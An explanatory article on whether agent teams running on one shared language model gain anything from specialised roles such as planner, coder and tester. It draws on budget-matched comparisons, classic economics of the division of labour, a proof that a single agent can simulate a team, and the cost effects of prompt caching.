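# Specialised roles in agent teams that share one underlying model

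## What an agent team on one model consists of

An agent team is an AI system in which several programs, each driven by a language model, divide a task and pass work to one another. Suppose a tennis club wants a web page where members can book courts, and gives the job to three agents: a planner that turns the club's two-sentence request into a specification, a coder that writes the program, and a tester that tries it out and reports faults. All three run the same model, so the tester has no more training in finding faults than the coder does, and the planner has no special knowledge of tennis clubs. Why, then, divide the work among three agents with different job titles?

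Human firms divide work into specialised roles partly because one person can learn and attend to only so much. People disagree about whether that reason also applies to copies of one model, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the copies share and how they can differ.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) describes most current multi-agent systems as groups of agents that share one model and differ only in their prompts, their tools and their place in the workflow. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an engineering article about a team almost the same as the tennis club's, in which a planner, a "generator" and an "evaluator" built whole web applications. At first, all three ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

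### Model, context and agent

The model is a trained network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. Providers charge by the token. The network's weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, determine how it turns input into output. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so the planner, the coder and the tester do too.

Agents that share a model can receive different inputs. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines the context as the whole sequence of tokens that goes into the model on one call, and the context window as the hard limit on its length. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, the limit is 1,000,000 tokens. The context begins with the system prompt, a block of instructions that stays the same from call to call. A coding agent's system prompt might open with "you are a software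 developer" and then name the programming language and the files to leave alone. The opening words, which state what the agent is and does, are its role description.

A model by itself only produces text. To open a file or run a program, it needs tools, which are functions in the software around it. That software puts a description of each tool into the model's context. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request with a tool's name and inputs, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

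An agent is a model running in a loop of this kind towards some goal. For the coder the loop goes roughly as follows:

1. The surrounding software assembles the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the planner's specification, and sends them to the model.
2. The model's reply asks for a new file containing the booking form.
3. The software writes the file and adds both the request and the outcome to its record.
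4. It sends the longer record back to the model, and goes on doing so until a reply comes without a tool request.

If the record outgrows the window, the software has to shorten it, usually by having the model write a summary. The coder meets two definitions of "agent" that differ in emphasis. An Anthropic definition, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted with approval in June 2025, describes an agent as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts more weight on planning and on acting with little or no human oversight.

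*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the software rebuilds the context from scratch for every call and that the model keeps no state between calls. So nothing in the network marks one call as the planner's and the next as the tester's. The software makes a series of calls "the tester" by keeping a record for it and sending that record with each call. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Ng granted that it may seem counterintuitive to speak of several agents when every call goes to one model, and compared the practice to splitting a program into several processes on a computer with a single processor.

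The team also needs a way to assign work. This can be ordinary code that calls the planner, the coder and the tester in a fixed order, or it can be a lead agent. A lead agent gives each subagent one part of a task, and the subagent reports back. In the tennis club's team, the planner could act as the lead agent.

A handoff is the passing of work from one agent to another, usually as a summary or a file. *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's manual for this feature of its coding agent Claude Code, lists what an ordinary subagent starts with: its own system prompt, a message from the lead describing the task, the project's standing instruction files, a snapshot of the code's state, and any skills named in its settings. (A skill is a file of instructions that an agent can also load only when a task calls for it.) The subagent doesn't receive the lead's conversation so far or the files the lead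 has read. In the planner-generator-evaluator system, the agents communicated through files, and the generator and evaluator agreed in writing before each stretch of work on what would count as done.

Agents can lose information in a handoff. If the club mentions that juniors may book only before six o'clock, and the planner leaves this out of the specification, the coder will not build the rule and the tester will not notice that it is missing.

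### What can differ between two copies

Two agents running on the same weights can differ in their instructions, the rest of their context, their tools and permissions, their computing budget, and the random sampling that selects their words.

An agent's instructions cover more than its role description. Those for the sample code reviewer in Anthropic's manual include a sentence that makes it a senior code reviewer, a procedure (look at the recent changes first, concentrate on the modified files), and a checklist that includes exposed passwords and missing tests. If a reviewer like this finds more faults than an agent without the prompt, the title may have contributed little to the difference.

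The rest of the context is whatever else the model receives. The coder's context fills up with drafts, error messages and its own reasoning about both. The tester's can hold just the specification and the finished program, so it sees the code without the coder's reasons for writing it that way. Timing also works through the context. Because the tester runs last, its input can include the program. Memory works the same way, since Claude Code can keep a directory of notes for a subagent between sessions, but the notes have an effect only once they enter the context. In contrast to a tester with a minimal context, a fork in Claude Code is a subagent that starts with its parent's entire conversation, system prompt, tools and model. Two forks with the same task would start out identical.

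Tools and permissions differ from instructions because the surrounding software enforces them. Anthropic's manual gives the example of a database agent whose system prompt tells it only to read data. A separate script checks each command and blocks any it recognises as changing the data, even if the model fails to follow the prompt. Similarly, a tester with no means of editing files cannot repair the booking page instead of reporting that it is broken.

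An agent's computing budget limits how many tokens of reasoning it may use before it answers and how many times it may repeat its loop. Claude Code lets a developer set an effort level and a maximum number of turns for each subagent.

Sampling also makes agents differ. At each step the model gives a probability to every token it might produce next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two coders with exactly the same context can write different booking pages. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and this source of difference almost disappears.

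All the agents in such a team use the same model weights. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, divides an agent into a model, including its weights, and a "scaffold" or "harness", which consists of the system prompt, the code that runs the tools and the other fixed components. A developer can rewrite the whole scaffold without changing the model. But training the tester's copy further on old fault reports changes its weights, so the tester then runs on a different model from the coder, though the two models have a common origin.

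A team is mixed-model rather than single-model if any of its agents runs on a different model, such as a tester on a smaller, cheaper one. Claude Code's subagents mostly run on the model of the conversation that starts them, but the developer can choose another, and for many users whose main model is Fable, the built-in search agent runs on Opus. A developer can only tell which kind of team they have by checking the settings.

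Papers usually call single-model teams "homogeneous" and mixed-model teams "heterogeneous", though not consistently. Xu and colleagues describe each agent by its base model, system prompt and tools, and count a team as homogeneous whenever all its agents share a base model. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) assumes that agents on one model can also observe and do much the same things. This does not follow, because the tester above shares the coder's weights but has a different context and fewer tools. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) uses "heterogeneity" for differences in prompts or documents among agents that share both a role and a model.

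### Steps, separate agents and roles

The term "multi-agent" tends to combine three decisions that a developer can make separately: dividing the task into steps or parts, giving those parts to separate agents with their own contexts, and giving the agents different roles. A role is the kind of work assigned to an agent, together with the instructions, context, tools and permissions that go with it.

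The tennis club's team divides the task, gives each agent its own role and keeps the agents' contexts separate. A single agent could plan, code and test in one long conversation, but that would only divide the task. It could also receive the planner's instructions at the first step, the coder's at the second and the tester's at the third, all in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues use this arrangement, which has roles but not separate contexts, to imitate a team with one agent.

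Separate agents without different roles are just as easy to set up. A lead could split the booking page into a calendar, a membership list and a payment form, and pass these to three helpers with the same system prompt and tools. In the auction paper's question-answering task, the agents that extract facts from documents are identical except for the paragraph each one receives.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares five team designs on multi-hop questions, which need several facts in a chain. These designs separate the three decisions further. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into ordered steps and workers take them one after another. In the subtask-parallel design, workers take roughly independent pieces at the same time. The parallel-roles design gives the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor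 and a skeptic. In the debate design, two debaters answer the full question and then criticise each other. In the ensemble design, several workers answer the full question independently at a raised temperature, and a judge then picks one answer.

| Design | Task divided? | Separate agents? | Workers in different roles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one conversation | Yes | No | No |
| One conversation, new role instructions at each step | Yes | No | Yes |
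| Sequential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subtask-parallel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parallel-roles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | No | Yes | No |
| Ensemble | No | Yes | No |
| Planner, coder and tester | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is slightly simplified. All five of Tran and Kiela's designs also have a planner, an aggregator or a judge alongside the workers, each with its own job, so even the "No" rows have some roles.

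### Why the spending has to be equal

Suppose the team's booking page passes more of a hidden set of tests than a page that one agent wrote in a single attempt. It would be natural to credit the roles. But the team also called the model more often, and a single agent can make use of extra calls too: it can reason for longer, or write five versions and keep whichever does best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for auditing comparisons of this kind, splits the team's lead into two parts:

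*team − single attempt = (team − best solo use of the team's budget) + (best solo use of the team's budget − single attempt)*

Each term is an accuracy. "Solo" means any use of the budget in which no line of work takes another's output as input, so independent attempts followed by a vote count as solo. The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of using a larger budget. In a hypothetical case where the team passes 70% of the tests, a single attempt passes 60% and the best solo use of the team's budget passes 68%, coordination accounts for two points of the team's ten-point gain over a single attempt.

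Nobody can measure the best solo use of the budget directly, because some untried use might do better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore treats the two possible results differently. If a solo agent does at least as well as the team while using no more of the budget, coordination has brought no gain over the best solo use. If the team does better, the result counts only if the solo agent used at least as much of the budget, and it shows a gain over that particular agent only.

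A team uses more tokens than its number of agents suggests, because agents read one another's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads what the others wrote in the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens as *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r* single attempts, where *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds and prompts as long as the answers (*r* = ½), the total is nine attempts, so a fair comparison gives a single agent nine attempts.

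An equal-budget comparison holds resource use constant in this way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six measures of resource use: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. No test can equalise all six at once, so the experimenter should name the ones to match before looking at any outcomes.

The choice of which resource to hold equal when comparing a single agent with a team can favour one side. Tran and Kiela match reasoning tokens, leaving out prompts and final answers. The single agent gets the whole allowance, and each of the *k* workers in the sequential team gets 1/*k* of it. This measure does not count the tokens the team reads in its own handoffs. Matching total tokens would count them, but might still understate the difference in cost, because an agent that continues one conversation can reuse stored computation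 for the part the model has already processed. Matching elapsed time tends to favour a team whose members work in parallel.

In the running example, unequal access to tools can distort the comparison. If the tester can run the booking page and the single agent cannot, the comparison measures the value of running the page, which a single agent could also do if given the same tool.

The planner, coder and tester are separate agents with different roles, whereas a lone agent does all the steps in one conversation. Comparing the team with the lone agent therefore does not isolate the effect of the roles, even if their budgets match perfectly. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to change only the roles and keep the separate agents and the division of work the same.

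## Why human organisations divide labour, and which reasons apply to copies

Over the past 250 years, economists have given several reasons for dividing labour among people. Whether a planner, a coder and a tester that all run the same model should also specialise depends on which of those reasons apply to copies.

### Pins, wages and mathematical tables

Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Division of Labor*, counted about eighteen operations in making a pin. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth points it, and so on. He had seen a workshop where ten men shared these operations and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought that ten untrained men working separately could not have made twenty each. By those figures, the workshop produced at least 240 times as much per man.

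The 240 is hard to interpret because the men in the workshop knew the trade, unlike the imagined solitary workers, so the figure mixes the effect of dividing the work with the effect of training. A team's lead over a single agent with a smaller budget similarly mixes the effect of dividing the work with the effect of the larger budget.

Smith attributed the gain partly to dexterity. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, one who sometimes made them could make 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300. He also thought workers lose time when they switch tasks, because they have to change places and tools and because a man "commonly saunters a little" before he settles to the new task. Lastly, he thought workers who do one simple operation all day are likely to invent tools for it. His example was a boy who had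 to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine, so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play.

In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, argued that Smith had left out the most important reason for dividing labour, which is that the employer can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. Babbage collected the wages and times for each step of English pin-making. Four men, four women and two children together spent about 7.7 hours of labour on a pound of pins. The boy who twisted wire for the heads earned 4½ pence a day, and the man who whitened the finished pins earned 6 shillings (72 pence). At these rates, the labour for a pound of pins cost just under 13 pence. A man capable of every operation would have charged 6 shillings a day for all of it, including the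 four hours of fixing heads that a woman would do for 15 pence a day. Even if he worked as fast as the ten specialists, the pound would have cost about 46 pence.

Babbage also pointed out that an apprentice who learns every process spends years doing so and spoils some material in each, while one who learns a single process becomes useful much sooner.

Babbage thought this held for mental work too. Gans (2025), in *A Model of the Babbage Firm*, starts from Babbage's main example, the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony produced for the French government after the Revolution. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight competent ones turned the formulas into numbers to work from. Sixty to eighty people then did the sums, using only addition and subtraction, so the mathematicians never had to spend time on them. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic,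 and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

### Limits that a second person relieves

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (reprinted in 2010), by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, describes the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his situation clearly and in detail, has stable preferences and is very good at calculation. Simon thought real people were nothing like this. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he defended theories of "bounded rationality", which assume that people have only modest knowledge and ability to compute. Someone with bounded rationality can simplify a problem until they can compute the best answer, or keep the problem realistic and settle for an answer that is good enough.

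According to *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2006), the central theme of Simon's work is how people organise themselves to reach a degree of rationality that none of them could reach alone. Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) quotes his list of what limits the individual: skills, habits and reflexes that are no longer conscious; values and ideas of purpose; and the extent of the person's knowledge.

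A second person relieves some of these limits more easily than others. If a manager has no time to read every report, any competent colleague can take half of them. If the manager doesn't understand accounts, a colleague helps only if they understand them better. A copy of the same model is like a colleague with exactly the manager's education. It adds working capacity, but no new knowledge or habits except what it finds in its own context. Simon thought limits of capacity applied to computers as well as people, and wrote of "the limited computational powers of men and computers".

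### Two theories in which workers start out identical

Two of the best-known economic theories of specialisation assume that everybody starts out the same, so their reasons for specialising could also apply to copies of a model, which don't differ in talent.

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994, first published 1992) imagine a product that requires many tasks, all of them indispensable. Each member of a team of *n* people does 1/*n* of the tasks, and splits the time available for each task between learning to do it better and doing it. People in larger teams have fewer tasks each, so they have more time to learn each one thoroughly, and output per person rises.

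Larger teams are also more expensive to coordinate. People shirk when they get only a small share of the proceeds, they hold out for better terms when others depend on them, and they pass on misleading information. Net output per person, *y*, is then

*y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β*

Here *H* is general knowledge, γ its effect on output and *A* the level of technology. The exponent θ measures how much people gain from time spent learning a particular task. λ sets the general level of coordination costs, and β determines how fast they grow with team size. The team is at its best size when one more member would add as much to coordination costs as to specialised output.

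In a made-up case where *A·H^γ* is 10, θ is ½, and λ and β are both 1, *y* = 10√*n* − *n*. One person working alone nets 9, while the best team has 25 members, who net 25 each. If coordination uses up twice as much output at any given team size (λ = 2), the best size falls to about six. If practice and study bring no improvement (θ = 0), *y* = 10 − *n*, and the best "team" is one person. Becker and Murphy show more generally that one-member teams are efficient when a larger team increases the output lost to coordination but does not raise output per member.

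When a team has only one member, that worker makes the whole product, and any number of such workers can work side by side. If ten tennis clubs each wanted a booking page, the efficient arrangement would be for ten agents to build one page each, without separate planners, coders or testers.

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) asked who should know what when people can get help from one another. He concluded that production workers should learn the common problems and pass the rare ones up to specialised problem solvers. This is the efficient arrangement when it is hard to match a problem with somebody who knows the solution. If workers could easily tell who knew the answer, they could go straight to that person.

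Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, give a simpler version for workers who start out identical. Learning costs *c* per unit of knowledge. Someone who works alone learns the most common problems first, and stops when the next problem is so rare that learning to solve it would cost more than it brings in. In an organisation with one manager, the *n₀* workers learn less than this, or the manager learns more, because they can share. Let *F(z₀)* be the proportion of problems that the workers can solve with their own knowledge, *z₀*. Every other problem goes to the manager and takes up an amount *h* of the manager's time, whether or not the manager can solve it. The manager has one unit of time, so

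*1 ≥ h·n₀·(1 − F(z₀))*

Suppose workers can solve 80% of the problems they meet, and answering a question takes the manager a tenth of the time a worker spends on a problem. Each worker then uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the manager's time, so one manager can serve 50 workers. Suppose the manager's knowledge raises the proportion of problems solved to 95%. In the time one worker spends on one problem, the 51 people solve 47.5. If all 51 had learned what the manager knows and worked separately, they would have solved about 48.5. The organisation loses 2% of its output, but fifty people never have to learn to solve the rare problems. If learning took little effort, or asking were slow, this arrangement would not be worthwhile.

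### The argument that copies need no roles

Specialisation reduces the time a group spends on training. Suppose ten people have to cover two skills, coding and testing, and each skill takes 1,000 hours to learn. If each person learns one skill, the group spends 10,000 hours on training, half the 20,000 it would spend if everyone learned both.

Suppose that, measured in the same unit, training a model in both abilities takes 2,000 hours. The total is the same for one copy as for ten thousand, whether each copy uses both abilities or only one. Assigning five copies to code and five to test therefore saves no training time.

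For Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, the crucial difference between human and artificial intelligence is that people can use their knowledge only in the hours they have, whereas an AI system's knowledge is available on as many computers as one can get. They put AI agents into Garicano's hierarchy and give them all the same knowledge. Their economy still has specialised roles, but the specialisation is between people and AI agents, who know different things. When the agents know as much as the human workers did before, some people move from routine work into problem solving. When the agents know as much as the human problem solvers did, some people move from problem solving into routine work. One AI agent would gain nothing by asking another for help, because both know the same things. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg remark that if one worker can't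 program a robot, ten similar workers will fail as well.

That is a little too strict for language models, because sampling can lead one copy to a solution that another missed. This is a reason to make several attempts, but not to give the agents different jobs.

One can state the case against roles in single-model teams as follows:

1. Specialised roles pay in human organisations because each person has to learn separately and nobody has time to learn everything.
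2. Copies of a model do not learn separately. Each has all of the model's abilities from the start.
3. Giving a copy a role adds nothing to the abilities in its weights.
4. Dividing work among agents has a price, since they have to write and read handoffs and can lose information in them.
5. So specialised roles in a single-model team have costs and no benefits.

In Becker and Murphy's model, workers start out identical but specialise because each becomes better at the tasks he or she does most. Copies with fixed weights also start out identical, but they don't improve with practice, so θ, the return to learning a task, falls to zero while λ, the coordination cost, does not. The common complaint that the planner and the tester are "really the same model" is therefore incomplete unless it adds that they stay the same.

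The claims about copies and weights are true almost by definition, although an agent's performance also depends on its context, and a role might affect how well the agent uses its abilities. The claim that roles are useful because learning takes time and effort is weaker. That is one reason among several, and the conclusion follows only if no other reason matters. Smith, Babbage and Simon all gave others, and organisations also separate jobs for reasons that have little to do with how people think or learn.

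### The reasons one at a time

| Reason for dividing work among people | What becomes of it among copies of one model |
|---|---|
| Each person has to learn each skill | Lapses for abilities in the weights; remains for material that each agent has to read |
| People differ in talent | Lapses |
| Switching tasks wastes time | Mostly lapses; leftover text in the context may have a similar effect |
| People who repeat one step invent tools for it | Survives, but does not require a permanent role |
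| High skill is expensive, so use it only where necessary | Becomes a saving on reasoning effort, or on a cheaper model |
| One person can attend to only so much | Becomes a limit on context |
| Several people can work at the same time | Unchanged; never depended on cognitive limits |
| Nobody should check or approve their own work | Never depended on skill, but two copies may be less independent than two people |
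| Somebody must answer for the result | Passes to the people who build and run the agents |

**Learning.** Specialising doesn't save training among copies, because they share the same weights, but it can save reading, because they don't share what each has read. Suppose the tennis club's page has to work with an accounts program and a payment service, and each comes with 50,000 tokens of documentation. Ten agents that read one set each take in 500,000 tokens, and ten that read both take in a million. The proportions are the same as in the example with ten people. Reading the documentation takes far less work than training a person, and reusing stored computation can reduce it further, but it has to be repeated in every new context, whereas a person learns a trade once. This gives a developer some reason to keep an agent on the part of the system it has already read about, but no reason to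 call one agent a coder and another a tester if both have to read the same files.

**Talent.** Firms run into trouble as they grow partly because they can't replicate good managers and other rare people (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*). Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes what might happen without this constraint. A future firm could run thousands of copies of its best engineer and replace all its middle managers with copies of its chief executive. It would never have to settle for the second-best person in any job, so it wouldn't need to sort people into the jobs that suit them.

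**Switching.** An agent does not slow down when its instructions change, since the model keeps no state between calls. Babbage added that workmen lose time readjusting delicate tools, so a large workshop keeps one lathe permanently set up for each kind of cut. For agents, the nearest equivalent of a badly adjusted lathe is a context full of text from the previous task. A fresh context removes that text, but then somebody has to write a handoff and the new agent has to read it. Specialising saves human workers the time they would lose in switching tasks, but for agents, handing work to a new agent often adds more overhead than switching does.

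**Invention of tools.** Adam Smith argued that people who spend years on one operation gradually see how to shorten it. A tester agent that has clicked through the same booking form twenty times can similarly write a script to do the clicking, which every copy can then run. But a tester that begins each job with an empty context doesn't build up years of experience unless the software keeps notes. An agent that does the whole job can also write the script as soon as it notices that it is repeating a step.

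**Paying for high skill.** All copies of a model cost the same per token, so a single-model team has no lower-paid worker, like the 4½-pence boy, to take the easier work. But an agent costs less to run when it reasons briefly than when it reasons at length. Suppose a brief attempt costs 1 unit and solves 80% of problems, and a long one costs 10 units and solves 95%, including all those the brief attempt would have solved. Making a long attempt at every problem costs 10 units per problem. Making a brief attempt first, and a long one only if it fails, costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units and solves just as many. This is Garicano's hierarchy, with the cost of running a model in place of the cost of learning.

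The arithmetic holds only if someone notices when the brief attempt has failed. In Garicano's organisation, workers know when they are stuck. A language model may instead produce a wrong answer that looks finished, so the saving is most reliable where an external check, such as running the code, can catch failures. The saving also does not require separate roles, because a single agent can put more effort into the difficult steps of its own task. A developer who gives the low-effort role to a smaller model comes closer to what Babbage described, but then has a mixed-model team.

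**Attention.** Models can do worse as the context fills up, well before they reach the hard limit of the context window. A second copy helps here, just as a second reader helps with a pile of reports. Xian and colleagues give an example involving tools. A single agent with access to every tool has to understand and compare them all, and having many tools makes it more likely to misuse one or ask for one that doesn't exist. Giving each agent only a few tools avoids this problem.

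This is probably the best of the reasons that still apply to copies, but it favours separate contexts rather than specialised roles. Three identical helpers, each given a third of the documents, would relieve the limit as well as a planner, a coder and a tester would. Roles become useful when the work divides naturally by function, so that the tester doesn't need most of what the coder has read.

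**Working at the same time.** Ten people who knew everything about websites would still build ten booking pages sooner than one of them could, and ten agents would likewise finish sooner than one. This speedup doesn't depend on cognitive limits or specialised roles.

Organisations use **separation of duties** to keep one person's mistake or theft from going unnoticed. In a well-run club, for example, the treasurer pays the bills and someone else audits the accounts, even if the auditor is less skilled than the treasurer. An agent team can do the same by giving only one agent permission to publish a page and requiring another to approve it first. But the club relies on the treasurer and the auditor having different blind spots, and two agents with the same weights may share theirs.

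**Accountability.** When something goes wrong in a firm, a division of responsibilities lets the owners find out whose job it was. An agent cannot lose its salary or appear in court, so the responsibility passes to people. Xian and colleagues note that the choices of the agents' designers and providers affect who is legally liable for a failure. Roles can still help these people find the faulty step.

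In medical systems, another example from Xian and colleagues, the case for separate roles depends heavily on how the developer divides the work. Some developers divide it by field of knowledge, with one agent for each medical specialty and a procedure for combining their opinions. Others divide it by task and put the agents in a standard sequence. If all of the agents run one model, the case against roles is strongest for the division by specialty, because the cardiologist and the radiologist know exactly the same medicine. In favour of dividing by specialty, Xian and colleagues mention that the system can pick the experts it needs and have them debate. The advantages of a fixed sequence don't depend on the agents knowing different things. Developers can look for errors one step at a time and can more easily make sure that the agents follow the rules.

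### Replies to the argument

Gans argues that specialisation need not depend on who has learned what. In his account, a firm already knows the answers to some questions, and new questions keep arriving that lie near or between the old ones. An expert starts from one known answer and works out the new one from first principles, which works less well the further the new question is from the known one. A routine worker makes an informed guess from the known answers on either side and is least reliable halfway between them. The expert can also leave the question unanswered and do research, which adds a new known answer that everyone can use later.

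The firm should put the expert on research whenever the new knowledge would be worth at least as much as the expert's advantage on the current question. Suppose the expert's answer is worth 0.75, the routine worker's answer 0.5, and the research 0.3. The expert's advantage is 0.25, which is less than the value of the research, so the routine worker should take the question.

Both people here draw on the same stock of knowledge but use it differently, and two copies of a model could do the same. A developer might instruct one agent to work a problem out from scratch and another to look for similar solved cases, and the two could be useful in different places. But most of the tension in Gans's theory comes from the scarcity of experts, who cannot answer today's question and do research at the same time. A developer who needs both can start another copy. The developer then has to decide how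 much computing to buy and what to use it for, and it no longer matters which agent is the expert. Gans treats AI as something that makes experts or routine workers more productive, and does not discuss firms made up of copies.

Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives reasons for both generalist and specialised copies. It imagines firms staffed entirely by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, a scenario Patel gives only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Patel argues that because thousands of copies share the cost of training, it would make sense to give an AI worker the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. Yet the essay also expects firms to use highly specialised "distilled" copies, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. Complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to take up many of a model's parameters (its weights), and a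 model with more parameters costs more to run. Plain facts take up very little room, so a copy specialised in plumbing might as well know physics too.

If this is right, knowledge still costs money, but developers pay less of it in training and more each time a model produces a token. A firm that answers millions of simple questions could save a lot by using a small specialist model, and Garicano's reason for not teaching everybody everything would apply again. But a specialist distilled from a larger model has different weights from its parent, so the reply supports specialised models and does not weaken the case against job titles among identical copies.

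Identical copies might still gain from specialising in two other ways. If agents keep separate memories, they may come to differ through their work, as workers do in Becker and Murphy's model. And if a model performs worse when given many instructions and documents, an agent with a narrower job may do it better without having learned anything. Either effect would raise θ above zero, though perhaps not by much.

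Even a small θ can justify dividing labour if λ, the cost of coordination, is low enough. Much of that cost among people comes from shirking and bargaining, which need not arise in the same form among copies because they do not compete for a share of the proceeds. Patel also expects communication between copies to become almost perfect, because they could exchange their internal representations directly. Agents in today's teams mostly pass text to one another and can still lose details in a handoff, so λ may be lower for copies than for people, but it isn't zero.

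Suppose θ is only 0.1 in the earlier made-up example, with *A·H^γ* still at 10 and β at 1. The best team size is one when λ is 1, but about thirteen when λ is 0.1, where each member nets 11.6 and a lone agent would net 9.9. The gain from specialisation is equally weak in both cases, and only the coordination burden differs. Someone who believes that roles do very little for copies could therefore still favour a team if handoffs were reliable and took little effort, and someone who believes that roles help could reasonably prefer a single agent if handoffs lost too much. Nobody can work out θ or λ from the fact that the agents share a model.

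## When one agent can do the work of the whole team

A developer can find out what the separate agents contribute by giving all of a working team's jobs to one agent and seeing what changes. Xu and colleagues did this in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. They proved that under certain conditions the results don't have to change, and in most of their experiments one agent scored about as well as the team for less money.

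### The simulation argument

Xu and colleagues describe a team as a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an agent with a model *b*, a system prompt *p* and a set of tools *τ*. The arrows show which agents can pass work to which others, and can have conditions written in ordinary code, such as "if a test fails, go back to the coder".

A run of the team produces a transcript of every message and tool result. At step *t*, a routing rule picks the next agent, *i*, based on the history so far, *hₜ₋₁*. The software sends that agent's system prompt, *pᵢ*, and the history to the model, which writes a message. The software then adds the message and any tool results to the history before the next step.

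The single agent in the proof keeps one conversation. At each step it takes on the system prompt of whichever team member would have acted, and the model sees the same text that the team member would have seen. Xu and colleagues' proposition is that this agent and the team produce the same distribution of transcripts, so that any particular sequence of messages and results is equally likely from either. They assume that:

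- tools are deterministic, so the same input always has the same effect;
- the routing rule depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs;
- the model always picks its most likely token, or else both systems use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. If the two histories match before a step, they still match after it, and they match at the start because both systems begin with the same task. In the tennis club's case:

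1. Both systems start from the club's request, and the routing rule picks the planner in both. The model receives the planner's system prompt and the request, and since the weights and the input are the same, it writes the same specification.
2. The histories still match, so the rule picks the coder in both, and the model writes the same booking page.
3. The tester runs the page. The tool is deterministic, so both systems get the same error message, and the rule sends both back to the coder.

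The argument works for any number of steps. It can fail if the tester tries the page against a live payment service that is sometimes down, or if the software gives the next job to whichever agent is free, because the history does not determine whether the service is up or which agent is free. The condition about random numbers is stricter than the conclusion requires. Two coders that sample independently will write different pages, but if they draw from the same probabilities, every possible page is as likely in one system as in the other.

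### How much the single agent sees

If the team's tester sees only the specification and the finished program, the single agent must drop the coder's drafts and reasoning from its context before it can copy the tester exactly. The software could easily do this, since it assembles a new context for every call. But the "single agent" would then make exactly the same calls as the team, and counting it as one agent or three would be only a choice of label. The proposition shows that a team on one model is just a series of inputs to that model, but not that one long conversation works as well as several short ones.

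Xu and colleagues built their version as one long conversation. It keeps everything and adds each role's instructions at the end, as if the user had just sent them. When the model plays the tester, it has already read the coder's drafts, error messages and reasons.

If every member of the team saw the whole history, the only difference is where the role instructions appear. If some members saw less, the long conversation does not reproduce the team exactly. The extra text might help the tester, for instance by explaining an odd design choice, or it might lead the tester to accept a bad one, so some developers hide it from reviewers. Xu and colleagues suggest having the model summarise older parts of a conversation that grows too long. But a summary also changes what the model sees, so the proposition then applies only to a team that would have received the same summary.

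### Reusing stored computation

The long conversation is attractive because it saves computation. To produce a token, a language model uses numbers called keys and values that it has computed for every earlier token. The software stores them in a KV cache so the model doesn't have to compute them again. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes how providers also reuse them across calls. If a request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the system reuses the stored keys and values for that shared part, called the prefix, and computes only the rest. This suits conversations because each request repeats everything so far and adds to the end.

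Let *Lₜ* be the length of the model's input at step *t*, and Δ*Lₜ* the length of the part that is new. Leaving aside generated text, separate agents with no shared cache process the sum of all the *Lₜ*, while the single agent processes only the sum of the Δ*Lₜ*. Suppose the planner's input is 2,000 tokens, the coder's 5,000 and the tester's 20,000, and each begins with the whole of the previous one. The separate agents then process 27,000 tokens and the single agent 20,000.

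Providers pass on much of the saving but not all of it. For Claude models, Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* lists a price 25% above normal for storing an input token and 90% below normal for reusing one. Suppose the planner, coder and tester all need the payment service's 50,000 tokens of documentation. Using three separate agents costs the price of 150,000 tokens. Using one conversation costs the equivalent of 62,500 tokens the first time and 5,000 each of the other two times, or 72,500 in total. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the cache expires by default five minutes after its last use, so a longer pause in the conversation would lose the saving on the next step.

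The proof and the saving apply to slightly different systems. In Claude Code, the system prompt comes before the conversation, and Anthropic warns that changing it invalidates everything cached after it. The single agent in the proof changes its system prompt whenever it switches roles, so it would have to reprocess the whole conversation each time. The version that puts role instructions at the end keeps its cache but is no longer an exact copy of the team.

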